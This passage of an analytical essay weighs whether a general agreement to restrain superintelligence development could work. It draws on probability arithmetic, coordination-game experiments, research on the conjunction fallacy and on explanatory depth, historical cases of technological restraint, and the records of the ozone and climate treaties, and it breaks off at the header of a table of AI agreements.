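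It also requires a next round. If a developer can win outright, or kill everyone, by racing once, then *d* is zero and nobody can punish it later. Restraint is easier to sustain when the dangerous activity consists of many smaller, visible steps, such as individual training runs, because rivals can respond before the last one.

### Many routes, many steps

Without a proof, the claim that a solution exists is a judgment of probability. Suppose there are ten ways to avoid disaster, such as a treaty, a limit on chip sales, a licensing law and a technical method of control, and each has a 10% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 65%, even though each will probably fail.

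Now suppose that all ten routes depend on the same condition, such as the American and Chinese governments both taking the danger seriously, and that this condition has a 20% chance of being met. If it is met, each route independently has a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one works is about 20% (0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰)).

| Number of routes | Chance that at least one works, if they are independent | Chance that at least one works, if all need the shared condition |
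|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

Two people can therefore agree about each route's chance of working and still disagree about whether a solution is likely to exist. An optimist who argues that one of so many routes must work is assuming that they are largely independent. If they all depend on governments taking the danger seriously, even 90 more routes would hardly help.

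It makes sense to combine approaches that would fail for different reasons. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort to restrain AI but rejects the view that safety researchers should more or less abandon technical work to pursue restraint. A technical method of control might succeed even if treaty negotiations failed, although developers would still have to use it.

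Within a single plan, each uncertain step lowers the chance of success, because all the steps have to work. If a plan has eight steps, and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the plan has about a 43% chance of success (0.9⁸). Leaving a step out of the description does not remove it from the plan, so a treaty that depends on inspectors still depends on them if its supporters never mention inspections.

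But someone who has written the steps down can add backups. If each step has a backup that works nine times in ten when the step fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan has a 92% chance of success. This is a good reason to write down what happens if a step fails.

The claim that some solution would work is never less probable than the claim that a particular one would. If a particular treaty would work, then some treaty would work, and another might work even if that one failed. So lacking detail does not make a general claim less likely to be true. How confident we should be in it depends on whether the possible solutions would fail together, and nobody can judge that without naming at least some of them.

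Even if a solution exists, people may not choose it. If the world can try only one of the ten independent routes and can't tell in advance which are good, its chance of success is 10%, not 65%. A Chomp player who knows only the strategy-stealing proof has a similar problem. On the three-by-four bar, a random first bite has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, and the player must then play the rest of the game correctly.

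### How detail changes what people believe

People often break these rules of probability when they judge a story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either alone. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% in the first group and 3.1% in the second.

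Professionals made the same mistake, which psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*, in a study at a forecasting congress that July. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland.

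People who see both statements might take the first to mean a suspension without an invasion, which would make their answers more reasonable. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this reading can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one statement.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. They warned that scenarios can mislead planners for a similar reason. A successful plan makes a good story because it is a sequence of likely steps. But a careful plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely, and people underestimate their combined probability. The AI Futures Project gives a similar warning about its own method, scenario scrutiny.

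Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce this kind of error. In another experiment, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men belonged in each group, only 25% made this mistake. The figure fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Someone reading an AI plan could similarly ask how many of 100 attempts would get past each step.

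Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler described a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge an event more probable when its description lists some of the ways it could happen, and less probable when the description lists the alternatives to it. For example, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", though the two mean the same thing.

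One explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the researcher. To test this, the researchers told participants to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

People also give too little weight to possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some saw a version that left out several of the main reasons. They should have added the full probability of the missing reasons to "all other problems", but they added only part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

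These findings apply to both sides. A critic who can't think of a way to prevent superintelligence probably gives too little weight to ideas nobody has had yet, and a planner who lists three ways a plan could fail probably underestimates the chance that it will fail in some other way.

The size of these errors is harder to estimate. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's estimates for two opposite possibilities sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, whereas support theory implies that they add up to exactly 100%. So we can't correct a forecast about AI by a standard amount.

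### Technologies that people held back

Precedent offers a different kind of argument. If societies have given up valuable technologies before, perhaps they could give up superintelligence too.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that restraint of this kind is common. She lists technologies that she thinks people have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons despite their substantial economic value, including nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, and Grace knows of no explicit international agreement that would explain this.

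These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. They don't show that people would choose not to build superintelligence, because the incentives may be different.

Grace also points out that some restraint needs no agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because it isn't in anyone's interest and people know this. She thinks people would refrain from building superintelligence for the same reason if it were dangerous enough and everyone understood the danger.

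One of her models can be used to calculate how dangerous that is. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there may be a disaster, in which case each player loses 10 units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. When the chance of disaster is below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt. Above 90%, building is like eating sand, and neither player should do it, regardless of what the other does.

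Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds are only illustrations. She acknowledges that few people are pessimistic enough for the sand comparison to apply. The typical machine learning researcher in the survey she cites put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. At those odds, her model gives a prisoner's dilemma, so telling everyone the truth about the danger wouldn't be enough.

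Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote *Bridging the Gap* with Charlotte Stix, collected more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States have started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

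Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember dangerous weapons and forget the ones that nobody made. In a separate comment, he said he had listed about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still needed investigation.

Some of the cases are weak evidence. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Governments gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost, and a government that drops a project because it is expensive or works badly might not drop one that works well.

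The list also leaves out the cases needed for comparison. If people had seriously considered 200 valuable but dangerous technologies and held back 160, we could be fairly optimistic about the next one. If they had considered 20,000, the same list would be discouraging.

Maas himself says the history provides no "blueprint for a reliable policy path". He found that states were more likely to give up a technology when it needed years of uncertain work before anyone could profit, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought AI mostly lacked these features. The public has since become more supportive of restraint, judging by the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll who wanted superintelligence to wait. But AI companies can still sell each improvement as they make it.

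In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts draws lessons from his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's closer studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can stop people from pursuing even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce the norms.

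These norms may be fragile. Climate scientists had largely avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was seriously tempted to cool the planet, since doing so would benefit everyone a little and no company could collect most of the gain. He expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create. Inspectors can also recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

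AI may also leave much less room for failure. With nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so a norm that stops 19 plants out of 20 removes most of the danger. The ozone treaties could also work despite some cheating. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, stopping 19 developers out of 20 might not be enough. Teller's bomb is a closer precedent in this respect because nobody built it, but selling it couldn't have made anyone a fortune.

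## What experiments show about agreement and about detail

Laboratory experiments offer evidence on whether agreement changes behaviour by itself, and on whether people still agree once they have to spell out what they want. Researchers let some groups talk or make pledges, prevent others from doing so, and compare what people do next. The same comparison isn't possible for geoengineering, because nobody can rerun its history without the taboo. Most participants in the experiments are students playing for a few euros, so the results don't automatically apply to governments and AI companies.

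### How much trust and how much detection

In the stag hunt between developers A and B, A should pause if it thinks the probability that B will pause is above two thirds. A public declaration can change the best choice for a developer whose estimate is near that threshold. If A's estimate is 60%, pausing is worth 2.4 to A on average and racing is worth 2.6. If the declaration raises the estimate to 70%, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so A should now pause, although the payoff for each outcome is the same. A declaration that raised the estimate from 20% to 50% would change A's beliefs more, but racing would still be its best choice.

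In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, however likely it thinks the other is to pause, so a treaty has to remove the gain from racing alone. Racing alone is worth 5 and pausing together is worth 4. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *q* and the penalty is 2, racing alone is worth 5 − 2*q* on average, which is less than 4 only if *q* is above one half.

Even with the penalty, pausing is A's best choice only if A believes the probability that B pauses is above 2/(1 + 2*q*).

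| Chance of catching a lone racer | Average value of racing alone | How likely A must think it is that B will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | No estimate is high enough |
| 60% | 3.8 | Over 91% |
| 75% | 3.5 | Over 80% |
| 90% | 3.2 | Over 71% |
| 100% | 3.0 | Over 67% |

Better inspections therefore reduce the trust that an agreement needs, but with a penalty of 2 they can't reduce it below two thirds. A larger penalty can reduce it further. With a penalty of 8, it would fall to 40% even if inspectors caught only half of lone racers. If they caught only a quarter, any penalty of 4 or less would be useless. A statement of aim doesn't include a penalty or a means of detection, so in a prisoner's dilemma a plan has to supply both.

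### Talking before the game

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't affect payoffs and bind nobody. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested whether cheap talk helps pairs of people coordinate. In one game, a safe choice paid 800 points whatever the other player did, while a risky choice paid 1,000 if the other player also made it and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore take the risk only if more than 80% sure that the other would.

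In a stag hunt without communication, almost every pair settled for the safe choice. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, about half the pairs reached the better outcome. When both could, about nine in ten pairs did. This is good evidence that agreement alone can change behaviour in this game, even when the players need a lot of confidence in each other.

The results also suggest that it matters who speaks. A player who makes the only announcement gets no answer and has to guess whether the other player believed it. Cooper and colleagues did not test an open letter signed mainly by outsiders, but it gives A even less information, because B hasn't announced anything.

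In their other type of game, the players also had a cooperative option. Both would do well if both chose it, but each could then gain by switching, as in the prisoner's dilemma. One-way announcements still helped more pairs reach the better equilibrium, but Cooper and colleagues found that letting both players speak did not always reduce coordination failures.

The developers' stag hunt is also harder than the game with the safe choice. In that game, players who intended to play safe got 800 whatever the other player did, so they had nothing to gain by lying. But a developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to pause and will promise to pause itself. The economist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise carries no information, because a developer would make it whatever it intended to do. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought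 this argument was strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Later experiments differ on how much it helps, but they consistently find that people coordinate better when they can communicate.

Talk can even help in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1977 Robyn Dawes, whose advice on group discussion Yudkowsky later quoted, ran an experiment with Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee in which small groups of strangers faced a similar dilemma. About a quarter of the participants cooperated when they couldn't talk, and about three quarters did after discussing the dilemma. Discussing an unrelated subject made little difference.

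This doesn't refute the calculation, which assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table. If breaking a promise made face to face feels worse than losing 1, racing alone is worth less than 4 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Presidents and chief executives may feel this way too. But a chief executive has to explain an expensive promise to shareholders, and may leave before the company has to keep it.

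### A danger with a known threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe could make a penalty unnecessary. They put German students in groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, everyone lost €15. The groups could agree on a target and make pledges, but neither was binding.

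Suppose nine players each give 15 chips. The tenth can bring the group to the threshold by giving ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which costs €6 and saves that player €15. No player gains by giving less, because the group would then miss the threshold. But a player who expects the others to give nothing should also give nothing, which makes the game a ten-person stag hunt. Most groups avoided the catastrophe.

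In other groups, players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once the group had given 100, each further €1 chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the player who gave the chip. With the usual 5 cents added, the player got back 20 cents, while the group as a whole gained €2. The uncertainty turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation collapsed, and catastrophe was almost certain. But uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm when players knew the threshold.

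Barrett and Dannenberg found in a later experiment that groups often succeeded when the uncertainty about the threshold was small. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews several experiments of this kind, reports that people facing an uncertain threshold cooperate less than people facing a known one, but more than people facing none. So a warning that a dangerous threshold exists may do some good, even if nobody can locate it.

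Nobody knows how capable an AI can become before its developers lose control of it, so the developers are more like the groups that failed. A treaty can set a known limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations per training run that Scher and colleagues propose. But this is only a legal limit, and exceeding it by a tenth won't necessarily cause a disaster. Developers may still be tempted to go over it, so the treaty needs inspectors and penalties.

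The possible loss is also much larger than €15. If each student had stood to lose €100, a chip given after the first 100 would have been worth €1.05 to the giver, slightly more than an expensive chip cost. A big enough loss can therefore make restraint worthwhile for each player even if the threshold is uncertain. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that fear catastrophe enough will also pause without trusting each other. But developers will restrain themselves for this reason only if they believe that the loss would be that large and that their own restraint would noticeably reduce the risk.

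### Targets, pledges and contributions

Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, countries set their own pledges and submit them to review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a small version of this process with 195 students in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth €1 each. Each player lost €20 if the group contributed too few chips to reach a threshold, which could be anywhere from 50 to 100 of the group's 100 chips.

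This was again a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would take home €24 if everyone gave everything, but could expect €14.50 if all the players followed their own interests. The group first chose a target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

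*Design of a Climate Agreement* (Barrett, 2015) lists the average number of chips a group gave in each version. The last column shows the risk of catastrophe for a group that gave that amount.

| Version | Target | Pledges | Contributions | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 84% |
| Review after the pledges | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72% |
| Review between rounds | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 73% |
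| Review at the end | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 62% |

In every version, the groups pledged less than their target and gave less than they had pledged. Reviews affected pledges more than contributions. With a review at the end, the average group pledged 16.8 more chips than a group with no review but gave only 10.9 more. If the reviewed group had kept its pledges, the risk would have been 17% instead of 62%. The increase in contributions is also uncertain, because with only ten groups in each of these versions, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine.

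Barrett and Dannenberg also paid the players for correctly guessing how much the others would give. Among otherwise similar players, those who expected one more chip from each of the others gave about 0.8 more, while those who had pledged one more chip gave only about 0.3 more. This fits the idea that agreement works mainly by changing what people expect of each other. But the researchers did not assign these expectations at random, and generous people may simply expect others to be generous.

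Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, enough for an even chance or better of avoiding catastrophe. All the groups that gave a lot had pledged a lot, but some groups with high pledges gave little. The successful groups had almost no free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg define as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer averaged more than one free rider each. When the other players saw someone free riding, they cut their own contributions in the second round. Success seems to have required an ambitious agreement, but one or two free riders could cause it to fail.

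The grades are a small reason for caution about companies that judge their own safety. At the end of the game, players graded themselves more favorably than their peers did, with an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6. When two players had contributed the same amount, peers gave a worse grade to the one who had promised more.

In some ways the students had an easier task than AI developers would. Each student could see exactly what the others had given, and all contributions were in chips. The countries that made pledges before Paris used several different measures, which made it hard to tell whether similar countries were promising similar sacrifices. A company that pledges to develop AI responsibly hasn't promised any particular amount of anything, and its rivals can't see most of what it does.

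But governments have tools that the students lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend combining pledges with other measures, such as trade arrangements that give countries a reason to join an agreement. The rules of the review may also matter. In another laboratory test, a different kind of pledge and review increased efficiency in every setting, apparently because cooperative players could find out at no risk whether their partners would cooperate. In *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, a review of the wider research, Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) also concluded that climate negotiators needed more ways to encourage cooperation, because the Paris pledges fell short of the agreement's goal.

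### Explaining how something works

Someone who signs a statement about AI may overestimate how well they understand how a prohibition would work. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers, flush toilets and helicopters. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

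Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that the illusion is much weaker for adults' knowledge of facts, stories and procedures. People who don't know the capital of Mongolia usually realize it, but people who know what a zipper does may wrongly assume that they also know how it works. They could easily make the same mistake about a prohibition, since its purpose is much simpler than its enforcement.

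Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the method to politics. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a national flat tax. After participants tried to explain how two of the policies would work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among those who gave their opinion both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest support or opposition).

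In another experiment, some participants explained how a policy works and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only explaining the policy made people's opinions more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that people can give reasons by appealing to values or general principles, without knowing much about the policy. In a last experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among people with strong opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had given reasons.

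If these results held up, supporters of a general statement would have a good reason to avoid details. If a campaign asked its supporters to explain how a prohibition would work, they might become less enthusiastic and give less money.

But other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three attempts in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), with 306, 405 and 343 participants. They published their methods and predictions in advance so that they could not choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify their beliefs come to hold them more strongly.

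Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) found the opposite of the original effect in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. They studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong, whose positions were more extreme when they had to set out their understanding of a policy. The result may not apply everywhere, because Hong Kong had recently gone through a severe political conflict and the policies were more controversial. One other team, Ebrahimi and colleagues, did replicate the original effect. On balance, people who try to explain a policy usually discover that they know less than they thought, but there is little reason to expect them to change their minds about it.

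Trying to write a plan therefore probably won't destroy campaigners' support. But a request for details may not expose a bad idea, because people can discover that they don't know how a policy would work and still support it as strongly as before.

The greater danger to a coalition is that its members will disagree about the details, and none of these experiments tested that. The participants worked alone and did not have to choose who would inspect a data centre or when a ban should end.

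Losing confidence in a plan also doesn't reliably show where it is weak. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one thing and then rate their understanding of several others. In the first experiment, all the items were mechanical devices, and people who had tried to explain one also gave themselves lower ratings for the others. A later experiment, with 264 participants, mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions. People who had tried to explain how a zipper works, for example, might then say they knew less about how snow forms.

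Meyers and colleagues also had some participants copy out a description of a room instead of writing an explanation. Their ratings fell too, and in the second experiment the drop was about half as large as it was for people who had written an explanation. So part of the drop comes just from answering the same question twice. A planner may therefore feel less sure after writing a scenario without having found anything wrong with the plan. A specific gap, such as the missing verification technology in the AI Futures Project's scenario, is better evidence of a problem.

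The experts whom governments and companies employ should know more than Fernbach's participants, but *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overestimate their understanding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that scientists may not be so different from lay people, but points out that science still works.

One likely reason is that nobody has to understand everything. A minister can sign an arms treaty without knowing how a seismograph detects a nuclear test, as long as somebody at the ministry knows. Similarly, signatories of a statement about AI don't each need to know how to monitor a data centre. But if they all assume that some other expert has worked it out, they may not notice if nobody has.

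### If-then plans

Other psychologists have studied whether people do more when they add details to an aim. Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a *goal intention*, such as "I intend to exercise more", from an *implementation intention*, which also specifies when, where and how, such as "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go to the pool."

A goal intention often isn't enough to make people act. In a review, Paschal Sheeran found that people acted on their intentions only 53% of the time. In a 1997 experiment, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report about their Christmas Eve within two days of it. About seven in ten of the students who had decided when and where they would write the report sent one, compared with about a third of those who hadn't.

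Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), with more than 8,000 participants according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011). The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of people without one. The people without a plan already had the goal, so the effect measures the benefit of adding a plan to it.

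In a newer analysis of 642 tests, *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. At the lower end, a typical planner did better than about 61% of people without a plan. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

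The benefits of planning can be much smaller outside the laboratory. In a 2011 study, Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent employees a reminder about a free flu vaccination at work. About 33% of the employees who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose reminder invited them to write down a date and time. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that gym members who planned their workouts did not go more often.

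If-then plans mostly help people who forget, get distracted or put things off. Organisations have these problems too. If a company decides today who will stop a training run when a particular alarm goes off, its staff won't have to work that out during an emergency. The findings probably carry over in this respect, although the experiments tested individuals, not companies or states.

The experiments are much less informative about cheating. A student who planned to write about Christmas Eve gained nothing if other students failed to write, and no rival offered the student money to stop. A developer may have a precise rule for when to pause and still decide at that point that it would rather win. Sheeran and colleagues' finding about motivation suggests that details help most when the people who have to act already share the aim. If a developer would rather race, the plan also has to change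 what the developer gains by racing.

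## What general agreements have led to in practice

The history of treaties offers a partial test of Scott Alexander's view that specific plans can follow a general agreement, because governments often state an aim in one treaty and leave the obligations for a later one. They did this for the ozone layer in 1985 and for the climate in 1992, with very different results.

### Two treaties that began without limits

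Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to study the problem and work together on it, but none promised to make fewer CFCs.

Two and a half years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Industrialized countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level, and to 50% by 1999. Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 they decided to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Sunstein reported in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

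The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is probably the best precedent for agreeing on an aim first. The delegates put off obligations to limit CFCs, but they also passed a resolution that asked for talks on those limits and set 1987 as the target for finishing them.

The members of the 1992 UN climate convention agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, without binding themselves to cut emissions. Almost every country joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls compliance with the convention perfect, because the treaty doesn't require anyone to emit less.

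In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries accepted limits that would cut their emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12. The United States never ratified it, and China and India joined without having to cut their emissions. Russia received more emission allowances than it needed. Canada promised to go 6% below its 1990 level, but in 2005 it was about 30% above that target, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2011.

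Barrett also describes a 1988 conference in Toronto, where participants concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Global emissions instead rose 32% by 2004. Barrett attributes this to no one taking responsibility for a target that everyone shares. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg did each take responsibility for a 20% cut of their own, but all four missed it.

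The Paris agreement relies on voluntary pledges. Barrett says in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* that it should be obvious by now that this does not work, which may be slightly too harsh. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would warm the world by about 2.8°C this century, compared with forecasts of 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Cheap solar panels account for some of that improvement, and 2.8°C is still far above the goal of staying well below 2°C. In January 2025, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the agreement for the second time.

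### Why ozone was easier

The United States, the most important party to the Montreal Protocol, would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had made them, which is the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein uses estimates that put the cost to the country at $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, were about $3.6 trillion if every country complied and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone.

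Kyoto looked much worse to the same government. One influential model estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, even if every member complied. Sunstein doesn't endorse these figures, and some economists thought they badly understated the harm from warming. He argues that American officials in both parties believed the treaty was a bad deal.

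A post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting the history of ozone politics around an imaginary cost-benefit analysis. The criticism has some merit, because the cost of giving up CFCs was not fixed in advance. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986, with a treaty in prospect, it said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. So the cuts were cheap partly because companies had begun to expect an agreement. This supports the case for agreeing on the aim first, but the approach worked because substitutes turned out to be possible.

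A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. No company is as central to climate change as DuPont was to CFCs. In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) argued that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures countries need to deal with it.

The trade ban gave other countries a reason to join. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a small country 3 units, and the ban costs an outsider 0.1 units for every country inside the treaty. With 20 members, staying out costs 2, so the country stays out. With 40 members, staying out costs 4, so the country joins, which makes staying out slightly more expensive for the next one. This is a stag hunt with many players. To get enough countries to join at the start, the drafters had the treaty take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries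 that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC use. In 1990 the richer members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. A country could escape this by leaving, as Canada did, or by negotiating a looser target. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) gives credible sanctions as one reason for the Montreal Protocol's success.

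Only a few companies could build superintelligence soon, just as only a few made CFCs. Most of them depend on advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, so governments could withhold chips from countries outside a treaty. But a substitute for superintelligence is much harder to find. Specialized systems like AlphaFold could provide some of the benefits, though not the commercial or military lead that companies and governments hope for. The United States would also gain less from acting alone. Ending its own CFC production reduced the amount in the air, but if it stopped developing AI, another country might build the same system a year or two later.

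Inspectors would find it harder to detect violations of an AI agreement than violations of the CFC ban, because a secret training run doesn't release a telltale chemical into the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

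Two treaties are too few to show what usually happens. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, about 82 of which reported results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

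The studies measured very different things, from trade to child health, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to the uncertainty in the study. This let them combine results in different units, but a small effect in a very large study can have the same z-statistic as a large effect in a small one. The method is therefore better for judging whether treaties tend to work than how much good they do.

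Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effects on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

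The researchers also compared four kinds of clause meant to hold countries to their promises: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement clauses, such as those allowing financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results.

Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses. One likely reason is that a country can withdraw trade benefits from a partner that cheats. Barrett cites American tariffs on steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida oranges, a year before a presidential election in which Florida mattered. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

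These findings are evidence against the idea that openness alone will make an AI agreement work. But governments did not choose their treaties at random. They may add sanctions to treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they are. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that there are too few good studies of some treaties to show whether they worked.

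One result gives some support to people who want agreement first. Studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact at its signing than after ratification or once it had legal force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than the resulting law. This would fit the experiments in which pledges changed what people expected of each other. Alternatively, countries may sign treaties when they are about to change their behaviour anyway.

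### The AI record

The table lists the main general statements, pledges and agreements about advanced AI since 2023. It also includes Anthropic's much more specific Responsible Scaling Policy for comparison.

| Agreement or statement | What its backers wanted | Who had to act | How anyone would check | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
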